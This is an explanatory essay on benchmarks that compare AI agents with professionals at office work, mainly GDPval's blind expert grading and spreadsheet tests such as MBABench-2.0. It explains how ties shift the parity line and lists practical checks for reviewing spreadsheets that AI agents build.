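# How quickly AI models reach human and superhuman level at professional office work

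## What human-level office work means, and what lead time measures

Much professional office work produces a file, such as a spreadsheet that values a company, a slide deck for a board meeting or a written report. AI models such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can now produce all of these, and researchers have built tests to compare them with what a trained person would hand in.

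One of these tests, *MBABench-2.0*, contains a task called DayMonthYear. Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) supply a workbook that holds only instructions, assumptions and questions, along with a short file of house standards like those a finance firm gives its staff. The task is to forecast a company's financial statements for every day of ten years, value the company, and answer 130 questions about the results. They estimate that a human modeller would need about nine hours. No single step is hard. For example, some costs are given as a daily average but are incurred only on weekdays, so a cost averaging $100 a day must be entered as $140 from Monday to Friday and zero at the weekend. But an error on the first day carries through to every later day.

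The finished workbook is the deliverable. The model is the AI that reads the brief and decides what to do next. To open a spreadsheet, it needs a harness, the software around it that provides tools, files, instructions and a budget. *Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) treats the model and harness together as the agent, and an agent always does the work. Poeltl and colleagues tried more than twenty agents, and one, Anthropic's model Fable 5.1 running in the company's Cowork product, answered all 130 questions correctly. It still failed the task because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon in the workbook, so anyone who wanted a later start would have to edit it by hand, and because the calculations broke when key inputs changed substantially.

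People disagree about whether that workbook counts as human-level work. Some hold that models already match experts at most office tasks when the task is well specified. Others hold that this overstates what models can do in a job, where requests are only partly explained and a colleague has to work with the file afterwards.

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, the business professor Ethan Mollick (2026) comes close to the first view. He judges the newest Claude model "almost" as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks a person can do on a computer. He adds that this leaves out most actual jobs, and he still found gaps in the model's taste. When he had it rebuild a famously hard 1941 poetry course as a website, the first version was accurate but joyless, and the model did not detect the problem. Poeltl and colleagues take the other view, at least for finance, concluding that spreadsheet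 agents remain far from professional standard.

### Two ways of scoring

In a blind comparison, graders from the relevant occupation receive the brief and two or more unlabelled deliverables, at least one of them by a person, and say which is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of 44 occupations, scores models this way. The headline figure is usually the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which graders judge the model's work at least as good as the human's. Parity is the point at which graders prefer the model's work as often as the human's. If a fifth of comparisons are ties, a model at parity wins 40% and loses 40%, so its win-or-tie rate is 60%. A win-or-tie rate of 50% would be below parity, because the model would win 30% of comparisons and lose 50%.

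A file can be judged better than another without being good enough to use, and the judgment depends on who made the other file.

The alternative is to mark the work against a rubric, a list of criteria written in advance. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) does this for short requests about complete workbooks. One task is to find the codes in a clinical data dictionary that capture patients who have not left home in over four weeks or who have arthritis. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly listed three of the eight housebound codes but did not mention that the baseline form has no arthritis field. Its answer met four of the rubric's seven criteria, so it counts as 57% in the mean score, which averages the share of criteria met over all tasks. It counts as zero in the strict pass rate, which includes only attempts that meet everything required for a pass.

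The gap between the two measures widens as rubrics get longer. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently, it would satisfy all of an eleven-item rubric (about the average length in GDP.xlsx) only 31% of the time (0.9¹¹). Real failures cluster, so this is only a rough guide, but gaps of that size and larger do occur. On MBABench-2.0, Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Claude Code harness averaged 90.1 points out of 100 at its highest effort setting, while the best pass rate of any agent was 16%. Much of this gap comes from the weighting. Correct final answers carry only about a tenth of the points and the rest go to things like labels, layout and error checks, so a workbook with wrong answers can still score close to 90. Returning the input file unchanged would generally earn about 50.

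Strict pass rates can mislead too. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), which tests everyday personal errands rather than office work, had agents choose a restaurant from conflicting records. Of 846 attempts, 828 picked the right venue, but only 220 passed. Another 518 failed only because they did not name all the source files the request asked for. Clients would differ on whether that omission matters.

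Rubrics have another weakness for comparing AI with people, because they can be used without having a person do the task. Poeltl and colleagues report no human pass rate because it would depend on how experienced the modellers were, how long they had, and whether anyone reviewed their work before grading. These are fair reasons, but without a human pass rate, a pass rate of 16% measures only the distance from a written standard. It doesn't show how far the agents are from people, who might also fail many of the 129 criteria on a first draft.

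### Four levels

"Human level" is too vague to test unless we specify which humans. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education and do the same tasks under the same conditions with the same tools. That baseline is sensible for general reasoning but too low for office work, since most adults have never done tasks such as valuing a company. An earlier Google DeepMind scale, reproduced in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), compares AI with skilled adults instead. A "competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of that group, an "expert" system the 90th and a "virtuoso" system the 99th.

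Few office tests have enough professionals doing the same task to locate a 99th percentile, so coarser steps are more practical.

| Level | The people who set the standard | What a test has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Adults who can use office software but have no training in the occupation | Basic operations succeed; the deliverable loses nearly every blind comparison with a professional's |
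| Competent junior | Graduates in their first years of the job | Routine, fully specified tasks come out right; graders still prefer the professional's work most of the time |
| Experienced professional | People with several years in the occupation | Parity in blind comparisons |
| Superhuman | The same experienced professionals | The model is reliably better at the same task, in a stated respect: quality, speed or cost |

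Blind comparison works poorly for the lower half of this table, because a novice and a junior would both lose most rounds against a veteran. Exams and tasks graded by difficulty work better there. *Mind the Gap* (2026) presents OfficeEval, which takes its tasks from a national certification exam in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, checks 7,118 criteria by machine, and scores models on the exam's own 100-point scale. It is a fair test of whether a model has got past the basics. For the next level up, MBABench-2.0 has difficulty ratings that partly follow career stages. In the finance-knowledge part of the rating, a task rated three out of six requires only a regular business degree, while a five requires work experience in a specialised field. An agent that completes the tasks rated three but fails those rated five seems to perform much like a junior.

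Any comparison with "experienced" professionals should also specify their years of practice. The time estimates in MBABench-2.0 assume a modeller with three or more years, while the experts behind GDPval had fourteen on average, so matching one group would not mean matching the other.

Superhuman could be defined more strictly as "better than every person", but Burnell and colleagues point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. Graders also disagree with one another, so even a model that outperformed everyone would lose some comparisons. "Reliably better" is easier to test, as long as whoever makes the claim sets the required share of wins beforehand (three comparisons in four, for example) and keeps to it over repeated attempts.

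What a model is better at matters as much as how much better it is. On GDPval, GPT-5 finished its tasks about 90 times faster than the experts, not counting the time to check its work, but graders preferred its deliverable only 39% of the time. It was superhuman in speed and below parity in quality, so quoting only one of those figures is misleading. Burnell and colleagues likewise treat response speed as a separate measure from ability.

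A claim that a model has reached human level is incomplete unless it names the harness, because the level belongs to the agent, which is the model and harness together. Koc and colleagues ran 18 models in the same five harnesses. Across all the models, the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of harness, with a median spread in pass rates of 47.9 percentage points between models and 8.3 between harnesses. Among the five best models, the harness mattered slightly more, with a spread of 9.6 points between harnesses and 7.9 between models. Burnell and colleagues recommend judging the whole system because that is what people use, though they accept that this is odd, rather like deciding that a person has become more intelligent because somebody handed them a calculator.

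### Lead time

Lead time is the number of months a model series takes to get from one stated level of performance to the next. For office work, the interval from novice to parity covers the human range of performance. The interval from parity to clear superiority begins when graders are evenly split and ends when they reliably choose the model's work. A further interval, from parity on a test to acceptance at work, ends when an employer or client takes the file and uses it. Graders can establish parity on fully specified tasks, but acceptance has to be judged by a customer's standard, which the Remote Labor Index, a test made from paid freelance projects, tries to apply.

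Older cases show how much these intervals vary. Grace (2020) estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that computer Go took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman play. In image classification, programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person and then three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). This tenfold difference is a reason not to apply either figure to spreadsheet work.

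The Go case also shows how much work it takes to date the start and end of the interval. Early programs had no ratings because they did not play in human tournaments. Grace could say only that they seem to have been better than beginners by 1987, so her answer is "more than" 30 years. For the end date, she uses AlphaGo's victory in May 2017 over Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Because a three-game match is weak evidence of general superiority, she adds that a new version in October beat the May version in 89 of 100 games.

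Office tests have the same problem at the lower end. GDP.xlsx came out in September 2026, and a test that recent can't show when models passed novice level unless someone runs older models on it. The harness and the human baseline (the work or score of the people the models are compared with) must also stay the same. If a developer improves the harness between two releases, the measured lead time shrinks even though the model may have changed very little.

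### Who builds the tests

AI laboratories build some of these benchmarks and also sell the models being tested. OpenAI made GDPval, for example, although the first results ranked a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, highest.

Firms that supply training data and expert labour build many other tests. According to Mercor's *Organizing human intelligence to power the AI economy*, the company pays experts over $4 million a day to train frontier models (the most capable ones at a given date) and also runs the APEX tests of professional work. Its clients are largely the companies whose models it ranks. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from makers of foundation models, according to financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Surge AI, which published GDP.xlsx, is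 in the same business, as is Parsewave, a partner in ShellBench that has built training tasks for leading laboratories.

Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that this double role can bias a ranking even when everybody acts in good faith. They trained two copies of one small model, the first on answers by GPT-4o and the second on answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two larger models stood in for the expert staff of rival data firms, and each judged both copies on about 800 prompts. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred the Claude-trained copy 49% of the time. The experiment shows how this bias could arise, but it used models in place of people, and Bansal and Maini say they do not see the effect in the published rankings of Scale AI, their main example. They would like evaluators to declare their financial ties.

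A data firm may also benefit from a test that models fail, since its training data might fix those failures. Each professional who wrote tasks for GDP.xlsx started from a workflow in which frontier models had failed. The best model's strict pass rate of 38.3% is therefore a score on requests chosen for difficulty, not the share of ordinary spreadsheet questions that a model gets right.

Academics have less commercial interest in the results, but the work is expensive. MBABench-2.0, led by researchers at Columbia Business School and ESB Reutlingen, took about 2,095 person-hours to develop, and running the agents cost more than $57,000. Its backers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Independent evaluators, who neither train models nor sell data to those who do, have the fewest conflicts of interest. Burnell and colleagues want such a third party to audit both tasks and results.

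Outsiders can do some of that checking themselves when the tasks are public. Poeltl and colleagues released all 101 of their tasks with solutions, so anyone can dispute a mark, but any developer can also train on the tasks. Garre and colleagues kept 67 of their 70 tasks private to prevent such training, so readers have to trust Surge AI for most of the leaderboard results.

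## Comparing a model's work with a professional's, blind

In GDPval, an experienced professional and a model each complete the same task from a particular job, and a grader who knows the job compares the two unlabeled versions. One task is to write a procedure for concierges at a private golf club in Hawaii, who book stays on the property for incoming members while they buy or build a house. The brief comes with two Word files, one listing the steps and the other containing screenshots. The deliverable is a branded PDF that the team can use on paper or on a screen.

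OpenAI's headline scores combine many such verdicts. Whether a score of 60% or 85% means a model works as well as a professional depends on which professionals took part, what they had to do and how OpenAI counted ties.

### The jobs and the people

Patwardhan and colleagues started from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and together make up about three quarters of it. Within each sector, they looked for the mostly digital occupations with the largest total wages. They took each occupation's tasks from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, and had GPT-4o label every task as manual or digital. They then weighted the tasks by importance, relevance and frequency, and counted an occupation as mostly digital if digital tasks made up at least 60% of the weighted total.

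This produced 44 occupations, which extend well beyond what most people would call office work. Registered nurses qualify with a digital share of 81%. Counter and rental clerks qualify with 64%, partly because GPT-4o classified explaining rental fees and advising customers on the care of goods as digital. The list also includes accountants, lawyers, financial analysts, film editors and mechanical engineers, so the deliverables range from spreadsheets to videos and design files.

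GDPval includes the same number of tasks from each occupation, 30 in the full set of 1,320 and five in the public subset of 220. Concierges, who together earn about $1.8 billion a year, therefore count as much as registered nurses, who earn $323 billion. A GDPval score is an average over occupations and does not directly measure what share of the economy's work a model could do.

The experts needed at least four years of experience in the occupation, and most had far more. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. About one applicant in ten was accepted. Most lived in the United States, Britain or Canada, and OpenAI paid them at least $40 an hour. They are probably better at the work than a typical person in the same job, so matching them is a fairly demanding standard.

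Each expert turned a piece of work from their own experience into a task, with a request, any reference files and a finished deliverable. At least three people, and five on average, then reviewed each task. A generalist checked it against the project's rules. Someone from the occupation checked that it was typical of the job and that a colleague could complete it from the information supplied. Another expert kept sending it back until it was good enough. OpenAI's models also screened the tasks for problems such as missing files or trivial work, but the experts could override the results. The median public task takes a professional five hours, and the longest takes 100.

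Each task must be one that a colleague could finish from the brief alone. This makes the comparison fair, but it also excludes assignments in which much of the work is finding out what the client wants.

### The grading

For the public subset, Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and had three experts grade each output, making nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. According to OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025), the graders marked the model's deliverable as better than, as good as or worse than the one the task's writer had produced, and wrote down their reasons. A comparison took over an hour on average, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours of expert time. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* calls this kind of exercise prohibitively expensive for anyone without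 OpenAI's money.

The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the file names but didn't change the style of the work. OpenAI's outputs often contained em dashes, Claude's often used the first person, and xAI's Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself as Grok. A grader who guessed that a file came from an AI might have scored it lower out of suspicion or higher out of surprise, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

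Graders also disagreed with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a pair of verdicts as 1 if they matched, 0.5 if only one grader saw a tie, and 0 if the graders picked opposite winners. Human experts averaged 71% on that scale, while two graders picking winners at random, with no ties, would average 50%. Random disagreement moves every model's score towards the middle, so even a model whose work is always slightly worse will win some comparisons.

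The nine comparisons on a task are also less informative than nine separate tests, because they all use the same human deliverable. If the expert did a poor job, every model scores higher on that task.

### Why parity is not at 50%

The win-or-tie rate that marks parity rises with the share of ties, and simple algebra shows by how much. Let *w* be the share of comparisons that the model wins, *t* the share that end in a tie and *l* the share that it loses, so that *w* + *t* + *l* = 1. Two equally good workers beat each other equally often, which means that *w* = *l* = (1 − *t*)/2. The win-or-tie rate of each is then

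*w* + *t* = (1 − *t*)/2 + *t* = (1 + *t*)/2.

Parity therefore lies at 50% only when there are no ties, and 40% ties would move it to 70%.

We need a model's tie share to place it on this scale. OpenAI charted wins and ties separately for the models in its first test, but its later launch announcements usually give only the two combined. The appendix to *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is an exception. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of its comparisons and won 49.8% outright, so 21.1% were ties and parity was at 60.6%. GPT-5.2 Pro, a slower and more expensive version, won or tied 74.1% and won 60.0%, so 14.1% were ties and parity was at 57.1%. GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% and won 35.5%, so only 3.3% were ties and parity was at 51.7%.

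The parity line therefore moved by nine points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. The headline score rose by 32 points, of which only 14 came from clear wins and 18 from extra ties. OpenAI does not explain why ties became so much more common. The model's work may have become closer in quality to the professionals', or the graders' instructions may have changed. The improvement was still large, since losses fell from 61% to 29% while clear wins rose.

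Parity is easier to judge by comparing wins with losses directly. GPT-5.2 won 49.8% of comparisons and lost 29.1%, so it was past parity. OpenAI also lists a "no ties" score of 61.0% for it but doesn't define the term. Counting each tie as half a win gives a similar score, 60.4%, and parity on that measure is always 50%.

People often confuse the win rate with the rate of wins plus ties. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* quotes Ethan Mollick's first reaction, that the model "wins 71% of the time", but that figure included ties, and the model won about half the time. A conference poster by Patwardhan and colleagues similarly compared wins plus ties with a "50% parity line". Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored about 12 points more than Opus 4.1, which put its wins plus ties at roughly 60%. That is clearly above a 50% line, but if a fifth of its comparisons were ties,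 it was only level with the professionals, winning and losing about 40% each.

The same confusion affects GPT-5's score. Patwardhan and colleagues list a "win rate" of 39.0% and define it as the share of comparisons in which graders rate the model's work better. But the number matches OpenAI's later figure for wins and ties together, so it seems to include ties. Transformer describes OpenAI's models as rising from roughly 10% to 35% in a year, which fits the win rate without ties. The research group Epoch AI also shows the rate without ties by default, though the public GDPval leaderboard it draws on reports both. For a model like GPT-5.2, the two rates would differ by about 20 points, so a quoted score is hard to interpret without its definition.

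### Scores from 2024 to 2026

The table gives the main series of human-graded results. A dash means that the text of OpenAI's paper or launch announcement gives a single figure for that model, without separating wins from ties.

| Model | Released | Wins or ties | Clear wins | Parity at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 12.5% | – | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 35.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | 35.5% | 51.7% |
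| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 47.6% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 49.8% | 60.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | – | – |

Claude Opus 4.1 was below parity whatever its tie share, because 47.6% is less than half even before any allowance for ties. (Patwardhan and colleagues at first described it as "just over half" and corrected this in the final version.)

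The models of 2026 are past parity on almost any assumption about how many comparisons were ties. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it would be at or below parity only if it won no more than that, which would require about 70% to be ties. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 won or tied 80.3%, which puts it past parity almost as clearly. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won or tied 67.3%, so it is past parity unless more than a third of its comparisons were ties.

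It is harder to establish that a model is better than professionals. If being reliably better means winning outright in at least three of four comparisons, GPT-5.5 meets that standard only if fewer than 10% of its comparisons were ties. If it tied as often as GPT-5.2, it won about 64% of them, which is a clear lead over experienced professionals but below the standard.

Some of the rise comes from changes outside the models themselves. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.2 had tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 lacked. It also ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning effort (how long a model works on a problem) than GPT-5.2. In the original experiments, more effort added up to 6.1 points to GPT-5's score and up to 4.3 to o3's, so the higher setting could account for some of the 12-point gap between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files before submitting them also raised its win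 rate by about five points.

Small differences between the top scores mean little. If OpenAI kept the original design of 220 tasks with nine comparisons each, the standard error on a score of 85% is between 0.8 points (if the nine verdicts on a task are independent) and 2.4 points (if they always agree). The 1.9-point gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 could easily be chance. GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI sells for harder work, scored 82.3%, below the ordinary GPT-5.5.

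The series stops there, at least in OpenAI's launch tables. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), published in July, replaces the human-graded test with GDPval-AA v2, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The new test uses chess-style Elo ratings to rank models against one another, and the table has no entry for the professionals. The tables in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, list neither version. OpenAI gives no reason, but the cost of grading and the crowding of scores between 80% and 85% may be factors. OpenAI has since replaced the model that scored 84.9% in April twice, so that score is out of date as a measure of what the best models can do.

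### File types and task length

An overall score can hide large differences between kinds of work. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) broke the first results down by file format. Claude Opus 4.1 had a win rate of 45% on Excel files, 48% on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text. GPT-5's win rate was 36% on Excel files and 22% on plain text.

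Both models did worst on plain text, which is surprising because language models began as text generators. Patwardhan and colleagues' statement that GPT-5 "performs better on pure text" doesn't contradict this, because they were comparing GPT-5 with Claude. GPT-5 did better than Claude on plain text, 22% against 14%, and worse on the other formats. The researchers also say that win rates on plain text remained low.

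The Decoder suggests that layout explains the pattern. A neat workbook or an attractive slide may impress a grader even when the content is no better, and plain text lacks this advantage. Claude, which graders praised for its visual design, lost its lead over GPT-5 on plain-text deliverables, which fits this explanation. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the text deliverables also come from different occupations and types of work than the rest. A customer service reply may be harder to improve on than a sales forecast. Separating the two explanations would require giving graders the same content with and without its formatting.

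In the 2025 breakdown, Opus 4.1's scores on spreadsheets and slides were both close to its overall score. OpenAI's announcements for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 give only the overall GDPval score, so we can't tell from them whether the models' work on Excel files improved as fast as their other work.

Win rates also fell steadily as tasks got longer, and were highest on those that take a professional less than two hours. A quarter of the public tasks take about 2.4 hours or less and another quarter take ten hours or more, so a model could be at parity overall and still lose most comparisons on the longest tasks.

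Results by occupation call for more caution because each occupation has only five public tasks. Transformer reports that graders usually preferred the work of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 to that of the human software developers. That finding comes from 45 comparisons per model against five pieces of human work, so one weak human deliverable affects a fifth of the comparisons.

### Why models lost

Patwardhan and colleagues used a model to sort the graders' written reasons into types of failure. For all four models they examined, the most common specific fault was leaving out content the brief required. This affected 3.8% of samples from Claude Opus 4.1, 5.4% from GPT-5 and 8.2% from both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Gemini failed to supply a requested file in 7.8% of samples and Grok in 6.0%, compared with fewer than 2% each for Claude and GPT-5. Broken formatting affected 5.1% of GPT-5's samples,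 nearly as many as missing content.

Graders cited factual errors in only 2% to 3% of samples, but errors may have been more common. Graders gave the reasons that decided the comparison, and one who has already noticed a missing section has little need to recalculate the totals. Winning files can contain errors as well. OpenAI quotes one judge as writing that an output from GPT-5.2 "appears to have been done by a professional company with staff", but still had minor errors to correct.

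GPT-5 lost about 61% of its comparisons, but the specific faults add up to about 18% of its samples. So in most of its losses, the graders seem to have preferred the human's work without citing any of these faults.

A second exercise supports that reading. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts from the same occupation to rate how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. About 3% of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. About 26% were "bad", meaning unfit for use. In 23%, the new expert disagreed with the original grader and preferred the model's version. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but worse than the human's work.

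These percentages cover only GPT-5's losses, which were about 61% of the comparisons. Roughly 18% of all its deliverables were therefore unusable or worse, and a little under 2% were catastrophic. That catastrophic rate would be alarming in a hospital or a law firm. But the experts did not rate the human deliverables in the same way, so we do not know how often an experienced professional hands in something unusable. They did not rate the model's wins this way either, and they could have missed a dangerous mistake in an attractive file.

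### What happens with a shorter brief

A GDPval prompt usually explains where to find the data, how to approach the problem and what the finished file should look like. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much this guidance matters by removing much of it, cutting the prompts to 42% of their original length on average. Expert graders then compared GPT-5's new deliverables with the human ones. The model did worse than with the full prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

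The experiment covered only one model, GPT-5, and its win rates cannot be compared with the main results because it used an earlier version of the public subset. It also put GPT-5 at a disadvantage. The human deliverables came from the people who had written the tasks and knew the full background, while GPT-5 had a partial brief and, unlike a colleague, no one to ask. A professional given the same brief would probably also have done worse, or would have asked questions. A fairer test would give both sides the partial brief and let both ask for more information.

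Even so, the short-prompt experiment is the best evidence within GDPval on the difference between a task and a job. The 84.9% for GPT-5.5 comes from well-specified tasks, and OpenAI's launch announcements do not repeat the experiment for models after GPT-5. Those models may have closed much of the gap, but the headline scores can't show whether they have.

### Objections to the test

Most criticism of GDPval concerns the work it leaves out. Patwardhan and colleagues exclude tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or communication with other people, and the model gets one attempt with no feedback. OpenAI gives the example of a lawyer who has to talk to a client before deciding that a brief is the right thing to write. The researchers accept the criticism and plan more interactive versions.

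Graders rated 89% of the public tasks as about as clearly specified as real requests, 8% as less clear, and under 3% as more detailed than they should be. So by the standards of people who do this work, the prompts rarely give the model too much help. This evidence is only partial, because the graders saw only tasks that had passed review, and the reviewers had insisted that a colleague could finish each task from the brief alone. The ratings show that such requests exist in these occupations, but not how much of a working week they fill.

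Transformer gives the example of recreation workers, one of the 44 occupations. A camp director might see managing activities and equipment as the core of the job, while someone at a city community centre spends far more time on bookings and paperwork. A few experts writing tasks from their own experience can't cover both well. The public tasks do leave gaps, touching 26 of O*NET's 41 broad work activities but only 208 of the 1,470 specific tasks in the researchers' count. The forecaster Peter Wildeford went further after the GPT-5.2 results, saying he had "no clue what GDPval actually measures", as quoted in *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*. That seems too harsh. GDPval clearly measures one narrow thing, whether experts prefer a model's file to one from an experienced colleague when both worked from a complete brief.

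The human baseline is a more serious problem, because each task has only one human deliverable, produced by the person who wrote the task. Task writers have an advantage because they know what they wanted, and their work may meet requirements they left out of the prompt. They may also have a handicap, because they were preparing test material at an hourly rate, with no client waiting and no job at stake. Either effect could shift a model's score by several points, and it is hard to say which is larger. A second expert could serve as a control by doing the same tasks from the same briefs. If graders compared this work with the first expert's, the second expert's win-or-tie rate would be the score a model needs to match a professional. The formula (1 + *t*)/2 gives the correct score for parity only if the task writer is no better placed than any other professional.

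Finally, OpenAI has a conflict of interest, because it builds the test, pays the graders and sells some of the models. Patwardhan and colleagues reply that they did not grade any of the work or produce any of the human deliverables themselves, and that the experts' pay did not depend on the outcome. They ran Claude, Gemini and Grok through their makers' own apps to get the best performance from them, and a Claude model came first in the original results. This is fairly good evidence against crude favouritism.

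Training can also raise a model's score without making its work equally more useful. OpenAI trained an experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether it could do better on GDPval, and it did. The training may have taught the model to make better workbooks, which would also benefit customers, or to produce what GDPval's graders like, which would raise the score faster than the usefulness of the work. An outsider can't tell which from a single percentage. Other researchers can download the 220 public tasks and pay their own graders. OpenAI's launch announcements would also be easier to interpret if they all listed wins and ties separately, as the one for GPT-5.2 does.

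## Checking a spreadsheet

A grader may prefer one workbook to another without having looked at a formula. A workbook is like a small program, with cells that depend on other cells across many sheets, so a reviewer can test it in ways that wouldn't work for a letter or a slide. The checks below start with the quickest and cover most of the mechanical faults that researchers describe in workbooks built by AI.

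### What to check, in order

The reviewer begins by opening the file in Excel, forcing a recalculation and searching every sheet for error values. Agents often write workbooks with openpyxl, a Python programming library. Grid's *An agent with a spreadsheet engine beats one without* points out that openpyxl can read and write Excel files but can't run the formulas in them, so an agent may save a sheet full of formulas without having seen any of the results. On MBABench-2.0, Poeltl and colleagues found workbooks whose formulas turned into #NAME? errors on recalculation, and others with every answer cell blank. Such failures account for 15% of the attempts with wrong answers.

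A workbook's own error flag can't replace this search. The model Grok 4.6 built a flag that counted the cells reading "FAIL" and showed "OK" if there were none. When a check broke, its cell showed #VALUE!, so the flag still showed "OK". Dozens of workbooks from several agents had flags that missed broken checks.

Next, the reviewer clicks on the results to see whether they are formulas or typed-in numbers. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026), the predecessor of MBABench-2.0, describes a trading simulation of more than 1,000 rows in which Claude's web app had calculated the results elsewhere and pasted them in. The numbers were correct, but nobody could trace where they came from, and they would not update if someone changed an assumption. A test that compares only final values would give this file full marks, but MBABench-2.0 counts a typed-in numerical result as wrong even when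 the value is correct.

The formulas must also point to the right cells. Suppose a sheet converts dollar prices to euros with an exchange rate in cell B1. The formula =B5\*B1 works in the first row, but when someone copies it down, Excel shifts both references and the next row multiplies by B2. Writing \$B\$1 keeps the reference fixed. Some reference errors don't show in the answer. In one MBABench task, an agent had to add up four quarters of figures for each date, and its range was off by one. The quarters were so similar that the final answer still matched the expected one, so a checker could have found the mistake only by reading the formula.

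A formula that refers to the right inputs still gives a wrong result if one of those inputs is wrong, so a reviewer who finds a wrong total has to trace it back through the formulas to the original error. Vals AI's *Excel Modeling Benchmark* (2026) scores formulas and values separately when agents build a financial model from scratch. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 89% on the formula checks, which test whether formulas refer to the right inputs, and 64% on the numerical checks.

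To find out whether anything is missing, the reviewer has to go back to the request. In one example from GDP.xlsx, Garre and colleagues' test of questions about complete workbooks, the request that came with a property workbook included a table of tenancies with "discounts ending or actionable breaks". A break is a clause that lets a tenant leave early. The model Muse Spark 1.3 found all six tenancies whose discounts were ending but missed the three that qualified only because of a break. The breaks were on a separate tab, where a filter also hid one of the three. Everything in the model's table was correct, so nothing in it would have made a reader suspicious. But a landlord using it would have underestimated how much rent was at risk, because the tenants it left out could also leave early.

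A reviewer can catch this by searching the whole file, including hidden rows, comments and pictures, for each condition in the request. In another GDP.xlsx task, the correct electrical cabinet was labelled only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet, and Gemini 3.8 Flash named a different cabinet.

A reviewer can change an input to see whether the workbook works as a model or only reproduces one set of answers. They might postpone the start date by a year or double the interest rate, then check that the results move in the right direction and by a plausible amount. On DayMonthYear, the ten-year daily forecast described earlier, 11 of the 14 agents running in commercial or open-source harnesses built a timeline that could not be moved. A reviewer can also find absurd results without changing any inputs. One agent let the share of customers using a product grow past 100%, which made the estimated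 market about 50 times too large.

Agents add sense checks of their own, but these often test very little. On one task, GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's Codex harness set each forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average.

The last things to check are units and formats. A correct calculation is useless if it mistakes pounds for dollars or thousands for millions, and unclear labels or very long nested formulas make the next person to use the workbook more likely to make a mistake. People make such mistakes too. Poeltl and colleagues cite Barclays' purchase of Lehman Brothers assets in 2008, when a junior associate's unclear spreadsheet led the bank to buy 179 more assets than it intended.

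None of these checks detects a workbook that correctly answers the wrong question. On MBABench-2.0, agents misread the instructions in 44% of attempts with wrong answers, for example by paying a full monthly salary twice a month. In another 28% they lacked professional judgment, such as by repaying debt only from cash and leaving a committed credit line unused. On DayMonthYear, seven agents reported a balance of 933.6 million instead of the requested cash-flow movement of 26.4 million.

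These two causes explain 85% of the wrong attempts by Claude and GPT agents, but only 52% of those by Gemini, Grok, Kimi and Qwen agents. The Claude and GPT agents, which were stronger, made far fewer errors in building the workbook but misread instructions and misjudged standard practice about as often as the others. As models improve, mechanical checks will probably find a smaller share of the remaining errors, and reviewers will need to understand the brief and standard practice in the field.

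### Progress from forum questions to financial models

*SpreadsheetBench* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests solutions automatically by changing the inputs. It has 912 questions from four online Excel forums, where users had posted their files and often explained what they had already tried. For most questions, annotators made two more versions of the file with different data, including awkward cases such as empty cells that should have held zeros. A model had to write code that gave the right result on all the versions, about three per question, so a solution that happened to fit only the original example would fail.

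AI models scored between 0.05% and 23.65% on SpreadsheetBench at launch, and Ma and colleagues reported a substantial gap between the best models and people. By June 2026 the top score listed on the project's website was 70.48%. The software vendor GPT for Work reports a higher score, on a verified subset of 400 questions, in *We participated in SpreadsheetBench and scored 92.5%*.

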